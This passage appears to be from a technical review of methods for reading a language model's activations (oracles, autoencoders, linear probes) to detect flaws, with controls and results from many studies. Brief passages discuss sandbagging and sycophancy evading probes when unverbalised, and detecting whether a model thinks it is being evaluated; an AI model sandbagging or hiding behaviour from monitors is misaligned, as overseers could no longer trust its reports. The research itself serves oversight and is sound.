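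On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, an inverter with half as many parameters scored 0.389 after the word-for-word training and 0.624 after four rounds of preference training. On the same questions, three readers that answer directly from the activation scored 0.423 (an activation oracle), 0.475 (a LatentQA reader) and 0.492 (the reader from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, 2026). So after preference training, writing out the text first and answering from it worked better than answering directly, even with a single activation.

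This makes text inversion a more plausible explanation for readers' success, but it does not show that readers rely on it to report flaws. All the questions were about the text's content, so no method had to report anything the target had concluded. The reconstructions are also no longer plain transcripts, because the reward favours texts from which Qwen3-32B can answer questions. An inverter might earn that reward by stating something the original only implied. Qwen3-32B also scored the final test, so the inverter may have adapted to that model in particular. More than a third of the reconstructions were highly repetitive.

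In another test with a different judge, the direct readers invented patient names in 87 to 99 percent of clinical summaries, while the trained inverter did so in 10 percent. The inverter recovered the correct name in 3 percent, within the direct readers' range of 1 to 9 percent, and mostly left the name out otherwise. This is an improvement for an auditor, because a reader that invents patients' names could also invent errors.

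The two-stage design also helps with flaws because an auditor can inspect the intermediate text. If the reconstruction contains "17 × 23 = 401" without comment and the second model calls the result wrong, the second model must have checked it. If the error is flagged in the reconstruction but not in the original text, the auditor still can't tell whether the inverter read the flaw from the activation or worked it out.

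### Removing or swapping the activations

Zhao and colleagues also asked their questions about the clinical summaries without supplying any text, and the answering model still got the patient's sex right 70 percent of the time. With the inverter's reconstructions, it scored 96 percent before preference training and 70 percent afterward. The later reconstructions were therefore no more useful for this question than no text at all, though without the control their score might have looked like partial success.

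Fine-tuning can improve these guesses, so the control should use the fine-tuned reader and remove only the activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports such a test. Its reader has two trained parts: an adapter that translates an activation into vectors that a language model can use as input, and extra weights in the language model that answers the questions. The researchers removed the adapter's output and kept the extra weights. The model still did much better than an untrained one on questions about properties such as topic or sentiment, because it had learned what the answers usually look like. It did far worse than the complete reader on specific facts and on the gist of a text, so those answers depended on the activations.

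Questions about flaws are probably closer to the questions about sentiment. "Is the assistant making a mistake?" has two possible answers, and a reader can learn from training which is more common. The wording can also suggest an answer, as when an auditor asks "What mistake is the assistant making?", which implies that there is one. Li and colleagues gave their reader activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and inserted false suggestions into the question. The reader's answer corrected a tentative suggestion of the forint to the New Zealand dollar, but agreed with an assertion that the currency must be the shekel.

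A reader can even take clues from the setup of its own prompt. Bai, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, trained an oracle on Qwen 2.5 7B and asked it how likely it was that the target was being evaluated. In one explanation, the oracle cited the structured format and the mention of a specific layer. The target's conversation didn't mention a layer, so the oracle was apparently describing its own prompt, which contained a layer number and a row of placeholder question marks.

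This could have produced a correct answer, since the target's prompts did come from benchmarks. Running the oracle with its placeholders but no activations would expose the problem. Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to their own oracle's narrow training. They did not find it in the published oracles, which were trained on a wider range of tasks.

Replacing the activations with another item's catches a different error, in which the reader gives the same generic description to many items and is sometimes right. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a similar check. The researchers fine-tuned a set of models, each associated with a different word, and counted how often a reader's descriptions of one model mentioned the other models' words. For versions of Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions of models unrelated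 to that word, and "song" was also common. These false positives explain why the reader seemed much better at identifying the "book" and "song" models than most others.

For flaws, the equivalent is to measure how often the reader reports an error in correct calculations. A reader that does so 40 percent of the time will also flag about 40 percent of real errors without using the activations. Its hit rate is informative only when compared with this false-alarm rate.

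If the reader's answers get worse without the right activations, it was using information specific to the item, but that information could still be the input text. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations and then asked it about currencies. Ministral named the right currency 85 percent of the time from text but never from Llama 3's activations. It had the knowledge but apparently couldn't recover which country the text was about. They acknowledge that better training might fix this. A reader that does well may need the activations only to identify the subject, and then answer from its own knowledge.

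### Whose knowledge does the reader report?

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people, to separate the target's knowledge from the reader's. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers trained targets on about 36,000 biographies and interviews but did not show these to the reader. The target then processed only "My name is" followed by a name, and the reader had to give the person's attributes.

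The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit common associations with the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the attributes, and Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, everything is made up: Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The trained Llama 3 reader scored as follows:

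| The target learned | The correct answers are | Country | Average of six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | original | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | shuffled | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Shuffled | original | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Fantasy | fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The target in the middle two rows had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France. The reader mostly gave countries that fit the names instead. It matched the original country answers 94 percent of the time, although this target had never learned them. That was a higher score than with the target that had learned them. The reader evidently recovered the name and relied on its own associations, as the reason-time account describes.

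A separate experiment used Patchscopes on the first ten layers and varied whether each model had learned a set of shuffled facts. When neither model had learned them, the reader gave the right attribute 1 to 3 percent of the time. Teaching the facts to the target alone made no visible difference. When the reader had learned them as well, accuracy rose to between 19 and 35 percent, depending on the layer. This agrees with the earlier case, in which the reader reported invented biographies that its target had never learned.

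The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues asked this target directly, it gave the right country 86 percent of the time and did at least moderately well on the other attributes, so the readers failed to report facts that the target knew. Li and colleagues suggest that readers may be limited to their own world knowledge. But a model can have a fact stored in its weights without representing it in every activation. Nothing in "My name is Gravos Brixuna" calls for a country, so the persona's country, Veloria, may not have been in the activations. Or it may have been there, but the reader couldn't turn it into an unfamiliar word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes this difference between presence and verbalizability.

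A good probe could have shown whether the reader overlooked facts in the activations. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe in a larger version of the fantasy experiment, with 200 people. On people outside its training set, the probe averaged 25 percent and the trained reader 24 percent, so the probe found no clear signal that the reader had missed. But the test was weak, because the probe had to learn from 4,096-dimensional activations with only 160 people as examples. The target also gave the right country only 20 percent of the time in this version, so there was little country information to find. Without evidence that the facts were easy to decode, the experiment can't show that the reader overlooked them.

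One of the paper's later tests gives the read-time account some support. The target had learned the shuffled facts, and its prompt listed a person's attributes and ended with "Their name is". The reader had learned the original facts, so it associated those attributes with other people. It never got a full name right, but it got part of the name right 3 percent of the time at layer 20 and 14 percent at layers 30 and 31, near the end of the network. Li and colleagues attribute this to the choice of prompt and to the two models' shared weights. The prompt may matter because the target has to write the name next, so its last layers would then represent it. If so, the reader picked up something it would not have inferred from its own knowledge. The effect is small, but it suggests that reading works better when the target is actively using the information.

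All these models have about 8 billion parameters, and most of the tests ask for short factual answers. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in a few other tasks and leave open whether it changes with model size. A flaw might also behave differently from a memorised fact. A target detects a mismatch between two numbers by computing it from the current input, whereas an invented person's favourite sport is stored in its weights and stays unused until it is needed. PersonaQA shows that readers often substitute their own knowledge, but it doesn't show how often they do so for flaws.

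### A trained text baseline

Most of the controls so far compare a fine-tuned reader with a model that wasn't trained on the task. Bai and colleagues gave both the same training. They asked a model for stories, with prompts such as "Write me a story about a lighthouse keeper", and always took its most probable next token, so that each prompt had exactly one story. Another model then wrote questions about each story, such as how long it was, what the characters' names were and whether the lighthouse was old.

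Two systems answered these questions from the prompt, before the target wrote the story. An activation oracle received the prompt's activations, while a self-report model, which was a copy of the target, received the prompt as text and predicted what the target would write. After training on the story questions, the two performed about equally well on Qwen 2.5 7B, and both were only slightly better than their untrained versions. The results were also close on Gemma 2 9B, and on Qwen 3 8B the trained self-report model did best. Bai and colleagues conclude that injecting activations isn't useful for this kind of prediction.

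The untrained oracle also did better than expected, although it had never learned to interpret activations. This raises the question of how much of the prediction comes from general ability, since any language model can guess that a lighthouse in a story is probably old.

The self-report model is a demanding baseline because it reads the same prompt as the target with nearly the same weights, and so computes nearly the same activations. The tie shows that saved activations added little to what a copy of the target could work out from the prompt. Both systems may have used a plan for an old lighthouse that the target formed while reading the prompt, or the target may have planned nothing and both systems guessed from the conventions of the genre.

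In another test from the same study, text clearly outperformed activation reading. On three benchmarks, self-report models based on Qwen 2.5 7B recognised an evaluation more often than the oracle or an NLA, each of which did so in fewer than 5 percent of cases. The activation readers may have missed something the target had represented. But asking the self-report model about evaluations may have prompted its conclusion, as any follow-up question can, so the higher score for text doesn't prove that the readers failed.

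### What ties and gaps mean

If a reader and a text-only control find the same proportion of flaws, the reader may have recovered the text from the activations and checked it, or it may have read a conclusion that the target had already reached, while the control reached it independently. A tie can't distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't show that the reader ignored the activations. The swap control tests for that, because a reader that ignores its activations will give the same answer when it receives another item's activations.

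Comparing individual answers helps only a little. In the story experiment, the oracle and the self-report model didn't always get the same questions right, so their equal averages don't imply identical methods. But agreement on every question wouldn't have shown that their methods were the same either, because some questions may be easy for any model.

Even a gap in the reader's favour can come from a poor baseline. The clearest example is Ministral on the original PersonaQA, where the text-only model scored 0.03 on countries and the trained reader scored 1.00. On the shuffled version, the reader's score fell to 0.01, so it had been guessing from the names rather than reading the answer from the activations. The text-only model had the same names, but it mostly refused to answer or used up the 20-token limit on chatter.

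An activation-reading method can also outscore a text-only model because it gets more attempts. On PersonaQA-Shuffled, Patchscopes scored 0.24 for favourite sports and 0.27 for board games, while the text-only model scored 0.03 and 0.00. Patchscopes had one attempt per layer. When Li and colleagues gave the text-only model as many attempts, it scored 0.19 on both, and most of Patchscopes' apparent advantage disappeared.

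For flaws, a text-only control should therefore get the same question as the reader, the same kind of training, as many attempts and at least as much space to reason. Space matters because an NLA's description is long enough to redo a multiplication. If the control has to answer "right" or "wrong" in a single token, the reader may do better only because it had more room to calculate.

A gap that remains after these precautions is evidence against simple text inversion. In the terms of conditional probing, the activations made the flaw easier to find than it was from the text. But the target may have contributed only part of the answer. If it multiplied 17 by 23 to get 391 but didn't compare the result with 401, the reader would have an advantage over a control that has to do the multiplication itself, and the reader could still be the model that detects the disagreement.

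Some tests avoid the problem of a weak baseline by asking for information that no text-only model could get from the input. Karvonen and colleagues designed their evaluation tasks so that the input text does not contain the information the oracle has to report. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* goes further by keeping the text the same and changing the model. It uses three fine-tuned copies of one base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. An NLA verbalizer trained only on the base model gave a different answer for each copy, although all three had processed identical text, which would give a text-only control no way to tell them apart.

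When the flaw is in the text, testing a reader only on the items that a text-only control gets wrong excludes many of the cases in which the target did represent the flaw. The best control is usually a model much like the target, so if the control can't find an error, the target probably didn't detect it either. A reader could therefore fail on all the remaining items and still be good at reading flaws that its target had detected.

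## What do probes show about the state before output?

Text-only controls measure what another model can infer from the words, while a probe tests the target's own activations. If a linear classifier can use the activations at the end of a prompt to detect a mistake in the question, or to predict that the answer will be wrong, then the flaw was easy to decode before the target had written anything. An activation-reading model could then have reported the flaw without any reasoning. But a probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the flaw, so its score means little without the details of its design.

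### How to train a probe for a flaw

Suppose researchers ask a target for products such as 17 × 23 and want to know whether its activations reveal, before the first token of the answer, that the answer will be wrong. They run the target on a few thousand problems, save the activation h at the last token of each prompt, and let the target answer. Each problem gets the label 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability:

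p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the correct labels probable. An activation often has more entries than there are training examples, so the probe could fit almost any labels perfectly. A penalty on large weights limits this.

When the defect is in the input, the label doesn't depend on the answer, so researchers can write a faulty question and a repaired version and train the probe to distinguish them. The flawed and sound items should come from the same source, because otherwise the probe can score well by distinguishing the sources. Mendi and Bent (2026) had this problem in *Why2Speak*, with an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides when to speak. Most of the moments for speaking came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the moments for silence came from ordinary dialogue. When Mendi and Bent compared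 only similar items, the probe's score before any reasoning fell close to that of a text classifier.

The test problems must also be new to the probe. If 17 × 23 appears in ten wordings, and seven of them are in the training set, the probe can give the other three the label it learned for that problem. All versions and all sampled answers of a problem therefore belong on the same side of the train/test split. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) follows this rule by keeping all code from one project together.

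If researchers train a probe on each layer of a 32-layer model and report the best test score, that score will be too high by luck alone. Nested cross-validation avoids this. Researchers divide the problems into, say, five folds and set one aside. They choose the layer and the penalty size using only the other four, test the chosen probe once on the fold they set aside, and repeat this for each fold. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) originally picked the layer with the best test score, then switched to nested cross-validation.

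Even a good score on new problems may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the target represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it recurs. The target has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang then compare

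selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

For multiplication, researchers could give each first factor a random label, so that, for example, every problem starting with 17 counts as "wrong" and every problem starting with 18 as "right". The same first factors would appear in the training and test sets, but in different problems. If the probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it may have succeeded on the real ones by memorising which factors tend to cause errors.

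A simpler check is to train probes on labels shuffled across items, which leaves nothing to learn and shows what score to expect by chance. In *Why2Speak*, a probe choosing among five categories should have scored 0.20 by chance, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29, which is the more realistic baseline.

Accuracy is misleading when flaws are rare. The assistant in *Why2Speak* should speak at only about 13 percent of moments, so a probe that always predicted silence would be right about 87 percent of the time. Most of the studies below therefore report AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

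### How well could any state predict the answer?

A flaw may depend on tokens that the target has not yet sampled. Suppose the target gets 17 × 23 wrong in three runs out of ten. The activation at the end of the prompt is the same in all ten runs, so a decoder that reads it makes the same prediction each time. It will be wrong three times if it predicts a correct answer and seven times if it predicts an error. At best, it can assign a probability of 0.3 to an error.

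More generally, let q(x) be the probability that a sampled answer to prompt x contains the flaw. For any predictor that uses only the state before the answer,

highest possible accuracy = average of max(q(x), 1 − q(x))

lowest possible log loss = average of H(q(x)), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Ranking the prompts by q(x), the probability that the target fails on prompt x, gives the highest possible AUROC. If the target fails 90 percent of the time on half of the prompts and 30 percent of the time on the others, the ceiling is 80 percent for accuracy and about 0.81 for AUROC. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would then predict failures almost as well as any probe could. If the target fails 30 percent of the time on every prompt, no probe can do better than an AUROC of 0.5.

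Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, prove a version of this bound for models that reason in continuous vectors instead of written words. They add random noise to the remaining reasoning steps and show that the best forecast of a correct answer, measured by log loss, is the probability that these noisy continuations end correctly. They run 16 continuations from each state. With sampled tokens, the equivalent is to generate 16 answers to each prompt and count the errors. The error fraction has a standard error of up to 0.125, so researchers should estimate q(x) from one set of answers and score the estimate on another. Otherwise the ceiling will be too high.

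The bound applies to activation oracles and NLAs as well as probes. If a reader predicted sampled errors better than q(x) allows, information about the answer must have leaked into the experiment. The bound doesn't limit the detection of defects in the input, because those exist before the answer. It also allows a perfect score if the target always takes its most probable token, since q(x) is then 0 or 1. The bound therefore can't explain a probe's poor performance in that case.

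The dataset in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows the bound at its most severe. Each of the four models wrote 500 stories in response to the same prompt, "Write a long story". Each model's state at the end of the prompt is therefore the same for all 500 of its stories, and a probe there could not predict which of them will open with a quarrel. Jung and colleagues take their activations from within the stories, after the sampled text has begun to differ.

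A probe may also forecast errors well because it has learned which problems are hard. Wang and colleagues separate this from information about a particular run by writing the chance of success after state z as

V(z) = μ(x) + ν(z)

where μ(x) is the average for the problem x and ν(z) is the difference that this particular state makes. On a model based on GPT-2, their readers ranked different problems well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.86. But among continuations of the same problem, the readers' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the actual success rates. The readers had mostly learned μ(x). An auditor who asks whether the target noticed a slip in one particular run needs ν(z).

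### What activations add to the text

Mendi and Bent compared probes with a text classifier at two points in the processing of their target model, Qwen3-8B. The target first reasons in writing about whether to join a conversation, then outputs a token for speaking or staying silent. The probes had to predict this decision. The text classifier was a logistic regression on the words of the prompt, weighted to favor rarer words (TF-IDF).

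Before the reasoning began, the probes had an AUROC of 0.664 (SD 0.034) and the text classifier 0.631 (SD 0.053), so there is little sign that the activations held a decision beyond what the text suggested. The probes stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the reasoning and rose only at the end, to 0.976.

This late rise is not evidence that activations reveal more than text does, because the text classifier was given only the prompt, and by the end the target had written out its reasoning. A classifier given that reasoning might also have detected the decision. Mendi and Bent warn that probes at this point may only recover what the target has just written. The same warning applies to a reader that receives activations from the end of a chain of thought.

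Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the target to give its decision directly, without reasoning. In that model, probes at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for text. A linear probe can therefore find the decision when it is set before the target's first token, so the low score before the reasoning isn't just a weakness of the method.

Another of their probes comes closer to detecting a defect in the input. It had to identify what was missing or wrong in the conversation, such as a false claim that needed correcting or a term that needed defining. It scored 0.506 before the reasoning, well above the floor of 0.29, and 0.335 by the end. The target model apparently represented the kind of problem before it had determined whether to speak. But the probe only had to distinguish one kind of gap from another, and Mendi and Bent attribute its success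 mainly to comprehension of the input.

TF-IDF is a weak baseline because it ignores word order. Jung and colleagues compared probes with text predictors that used embeddings from a separate model, gemini-embedding-2, which represents a passage as 3,072 numbers. An annotating model had divided the 2,000 stories into 23,355 events and marked whether each event changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. The probes received the activation at the end of one event and predicted these properties for later events. The text predictors received an embedding of the same stretch of story, or the average of embeddings of its parts. For each model, 300 stories were used for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for testing.

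The probes predicted event types better than base rates for at least the next four events, but they beat both text predictors only for the first of these. For that event, their lead over the better text predictor was between 0.041 and 0.090 in average precision, which measures how well a ranking places true cases near the top. A story's earlier events limit what can plausibly happen later, and the text predictors could use that as well as the probes could. The activations seem to add some information about what the model is about to write, although a stronger text predictor might close the gap.

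Text can also help a probe by naming the behaviour the probe is supposed to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests this for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), sycophancy and bias. A system prompt may tell the target to behave in one of these ways, or the target may mention the behaviour in its reasoning. In the ICML version of the paper, filtering out this text lowers the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 (almost exactly chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

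For flaws, the equivalent text would be a remark such as "wait, that can't be right" in the target's reasoning. A probe trained on activations that include the remark could learn to detect doubt already stated in the text. Using activations from before the first output token prevents this, unless the prompt itself mentions the flaw.

### The target's own plan, or any model's?

A probe can outperform the text and still find only what any competent model would infer from the prompt. To test for this, Nedungadi and colleagues asked eight text-only models to write short programs that draw pictures on a 24-by-24-pixel grid. A prompt such as "a house on a hill" leaves the layout open, so the same model draws something slightly different each time. The researchers then applied ridge regression, a linear method for predicting quantities, to the activations from before the model wrote any code, to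 predict which parts of the grid it would fill.

The first version of the experiment left the probes little room to beat a text baseline. The probes had to predict a single reference drawing for each of 145 prompts. To estimate how well a probe could do, the team averaged each model's own repeated drawings, which they call its consensus. The consensus predicted the reference with a mean score of 0.688, while the text baseline scored 0.625. For four of the models, the difference was less than 0.05, so if a probe had failed to beat the baseline, the team could not have concluded anything about the activations.

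The consensus is a strict limit on a probe's performance only if the model drew the reference itself, although Nedungadi and colleagues describe it as a limit that no probe can beat. Two models drew all the references, and only one of them was among the eight models, so for the other seven the consensus is only a rough guide.

The team then had the probes predict the consensus itself, measured as how often the model fills each of 36 blocks of the grid. All eight probes now beat the text baseline, explaining on average 16 percentage points more of the variance in the layouts. When the team paired the activations with the wrong prompts, the probes explained none of the variance.

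Next, the team refitted each model's probe to predict the other models' drawings. If the activations contained a plan for the model's own drawing, they should have predicted that drawing better than any other model's. This happened for only one of the eight models, and R², the fraction of variance explained, averaged 0.015 higher for a model's own drawings.

For two of the larger models, the team also divided each consensus into the average layout of the other seven models and what remained after subtracting it:

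| What the probe predicts | GLM-4 32B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Layout shared with other models, from text | 0.289 | 0.293 |
| Layout shared with other models, from activations | 0.550 | 0.573 |
| What is specific to this model, from activations | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Ceiling for the specific part | 0.883 | 0.941 |

The numbers are R² values. The ceiling measures how well one half of a model's drawings predicts the other half, and it shows that the models have stable habits of their own, which the probes could not find before drawing began. The layout the prompt implied was easier to decode from the activations than from the words, but a linear decoder found no sign of the particular picture the model would draw.

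Researchers could apply the same test to wrong answers. They would train a probe on the target's activations to predict the target's errors, then refit it to predict the errors of comparable models on the same problems. If it does equally well on both, it probably detects how difficult the problems are. To show that the target represents something about its own coming error, the probe would have to predict errors that the other models don't make.

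### Evidence from code, trivia and faulty questions

When the target reviews code, security holes are defects in its input. Wiryadi trained probes on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one fixed, covering four types of weakness. For each function, the probe received a single summary of the reviewer's activations across the tokens as it read the code. The test used real vulnerabilities of other types. In 147 cases, the fix had changed only one function, and the probe counted as correct if it scored the vulnerable version as riskier than the fixed one.

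Wiryadi compared this with asking the same reviewer whether the code was vulnerable. To get a score from the answer, he compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The figures are percentages of pairs in the right order:

| Reviewer | Asked directly | Asked with examples | Asked after written reasoning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8 | 44.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
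| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.6 | 35.4 | 44.7 | 60.8 |
| Devstral-Small | 48.6 | 45.6 | 53.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 49.3 | 56.2 | 63.4 |

The probe scored highest for every reviewer, but its lead over the answer given after written reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. The reviewers' literal answers were much less useful than these probabilities, because in 72 to 97 percent of cases a reviewer wrote the same word for both versions.

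The activations therefore contained a weak signal that the reviewer's answers mostly left out. It's less clear whether the reviewer represented the code as insecure. The probe had learned from labelled pairs what a fix looks like, while the prompted reviewer had at most a few examples. Fixes often add recognisable code, such as a check on the user's input, and the probe may have associated these additions with safety. A text classifier trained on the same pairs would show how much of the probe's accuracy they explain. The probe's success on new types of weakness suggests that it learned more than how programmers prevent one kind of attack. In preliminary runs, however, it scored at chance on the types that occur mostly in C and C++.

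Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, looked for errors that the target was about to make. They gave seven models 500 trivia questions, always took the most probable next token, and marked an answer as wrong if it didn't match the accepted one. Probes received activations from before the first answer token and from the next four positions. The comparison was the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in its finished answer. The AUROCs were:

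| Model | Probe before the answer | Best probe at any of the five positions | Confidence in the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

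Confidence predicted errors better than the probe did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap is 0.157 according to the paper's abstract, but 0.101 according to the figures in its table. The probe has the advantage of working before the target has written anything, so Roy and colleagues suggest using it to flag questions early, for example to start a search for sources.

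The signal before the answer is modest, and it may come from the question. Some trivia topics are harder than others, and a classifier that read only the question could learn which. Without a comparison to such a classifier, a score of 0.63 doesn't show that Qwen represented its own ignorance. The Pythia-410M result gives particular reason for caution, because the best layer was the embedding layer, where the model has not yet processed the question. Roy and colleagues say this result could be an artefact of how they extracted the activations.

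Questions with no valid answer provide a different kind of evidence. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions, mostly from students. One is to find the F1 score of a classifier with 95 percent accuracy, 90 percent precision and 85 percent recall on balanced data. GPT-4 calculated 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it explained that the three figures can't all be true.

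The team tested four older models on 1,000 such questions. When simply asked to answer, the models pointed out the fault in 10 to 35 percent of cases. When asked directly whether there was an issue, they did so in 75 to 95 percent. Qwen2.5-72B changed the most, from 10.8 to 95.0 percent. However, every test question was faulty, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 percent. Interpreting these results also requires the models' false-alarm rate on sound questions.

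The direct question may have led Qwen to find the faults, as a follow-up question might, so the experiment doesn't establish that Qwen had already noticed them when it answered the plain request. Probes at the end of the plain prompt, trained on faulty questions and repaired versions of them, could help show whether it had. Such probes have some chance of success, since earlier work by Lavi and colleagues, cited by Ahn and colleagues, found linear directions that indicated whether a question was answerable.

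To fix the problem, they fine-tuned a model to begin each reply with a control token that commits it to either diagnosing the question or answering it. The model chooses this token from its state at the end of the prompt, so the choice works much like a probe. A version trained on GPT's outputs chose diagnosis for 54 percent of the faulty questions, but also for 32 percent of the questions in one ordinary reasoning benchmark and 20 percent in another. A single pass through the fine-tuned network could thus separate faulty from sound questions to some extent, although the datasets also differ in style. Because the training changed the network, this doesn't show that the original model made the same distinction.

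### What a probe cannot settle

A failed probe doesn't prove that the flaw is absent. The target may encode it in a way that a weighted sum can't extract, as with the mismatch between two numbers that are each easy to decode. Wang and colleagues tested decoders on whether a given number appears in the reference solution to a mathematical word problem, which requires comparing the number with the target's state. A linear probe was right 50.1 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A small neural network reached 68 percent on one target and 63 percent on the other, and the team's own reader reached 76 and 74 percent. But a more powerful decoder can succeed even when the target doesn't encode the flaw, because the decoder may do the comparison itself.

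The sandbagging score of 0.51 is also ambiguous, because the models may not have represented that they were sandbagging, or may have represented it in a form or at a layer that the probe didn't cover. In the trivia experiment, nonlinear encoding is a less likely explanation for the low scores, because replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised them by only about one percent.

A successful probe doesn't show that the target model uses the signal. Jung and colleagues found that their probes predicted events between characters well in both OLMo and Gemma. They then added the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracted it, while the models wrote new stories. In OLMo, at one of the higher strengths, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. In Gemma, both adding and subtracting the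 direction reduced the share at higher strengths, and much of the text degenerated.

Roy and colleagues tried something similar with their probes' directions for wrong answers. They tested seven models at six strengths, and not one wrong answer became correct. They conclude that the directions may only correlate with error, or that their intervention was too simple. A more basic reason to expect failure is that a direction for "this answer will be wrong" doesn't contain the right answer, so changing it can't supply a fact the model never learned. It would be fairer to test whether the change makes the model hedge or decline to answer.

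A successful probe also doesn't show how an activation-reading model arrived at its description. An activation oracle may redo the multiplication even when the activation already marks 401 as wrong. The probe and the oracle both tend to succeed on easy errors and fail on hard ones, so their agreement across many items doesn't show whether the oracle read the error or recomputed the answer.

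## What happens when the words match but the internal state differs?

A reader that correctly calls 401 wrong may have recovered "17 × 23 = 401" from the activations and redone the multiplication. Researchers can make this route harder by changing the earlier text while keeping the words at the extraction point the same. Suppose a target reads "17 × 23 = 401" in one run and "17 × 23 = 391" in another, and both runs continue with "That means we only need to". If the reader receives only the activations of that last phrase, recovering the phrase doesn't help it identify the error, because both runs contain the same phrase. The activations still differ, since attention brings in information from the earlier text.

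Let s be the shared phrase, c₁ the earlier text with the flaw, c₀ the earlier text without it, and H(c, s) the activations at s when the target has read c first. The quantity of interest is

D = P(reader reports the flaw | H(c₁, s)) − P(reader reports the flaw | H(c₀, s))

A reader that relies only on the phrase, the question or its own habits has a D of 0. If D is clearly positive, the reader has used information that the activations carried over from earlier text. This may be the target's conclusion that the result is wrong, or just the numbers 17, 23 and 401, from which the reader worked out the mismatch. Matching the words therefore rules out copying from the phrase, but not from earlier text.

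A D of 0 is ambiguous too. The target may not represent the flaw at those tokens, or the reader may be unable to put it into words.

### Problems with a missing fact

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* applied this design to problems that lacked a necessary fact. Jakkli and colleagues used the published oracle for Qwen3 32B and, after comparing layers, took activations from layer 32 of 64. They wrote 25 pairs of problems. In one pair, the complete version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gives only its floor area.

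Qwen wrote a solution to each problem and became visibly confused when a fact was missing. From these solutions the team took 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", which occur with both kinds of problem and don't reveal whether anything is missing. In a third condition, they ran Qwen on the incomplete problem but inserted the exact words from the complete problem's solution at the extraction point. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information:

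| Problem | Words at the extraction point | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem's solution | 57% |

The first and third rows have identical words, and D is −2 percentage points. The oracle classified 53 of the 54 phrases the same way in both rows. The percentages correspond to 32 and 31 phrases, so the one answer that changed went in the wrong direction.

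Without the third condition, the difference between 59 and 78 percent would have looked like a modest ability to detect missing facts. That difference disappeared when the words matched, so the oracle was probably responding to the wording, though inserting words that Qwen would not have written there may also have disturbed its internal state. According to the body of the post, the oracle never identified the missing fact, but the post's summary reports one success in 54. The abstract of the workshop version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, says, without giving a count, that the oracle cannot identify what the target is confused about.

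This is good evidence that the oracle's reports of missing information did not come from reading Qwen's confusion. It is less clear whether the activations at those tokens contained any confusion to read. Qwen expressed confusion elsewhere in the solution, but to continue a phrase like "No, because it's a", it mainly has to predict the next word. The different earlier text almost certainly changes the activations, but the change may not be easy to decode as "a fact is missing". Jakkli and colleagues did not train a probe to distinguish the first condition from the third. If such a probe had succeeded, it would have shown that the activations contained the difference and the oracle failed to read it.

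### Editing the reason for a second thought

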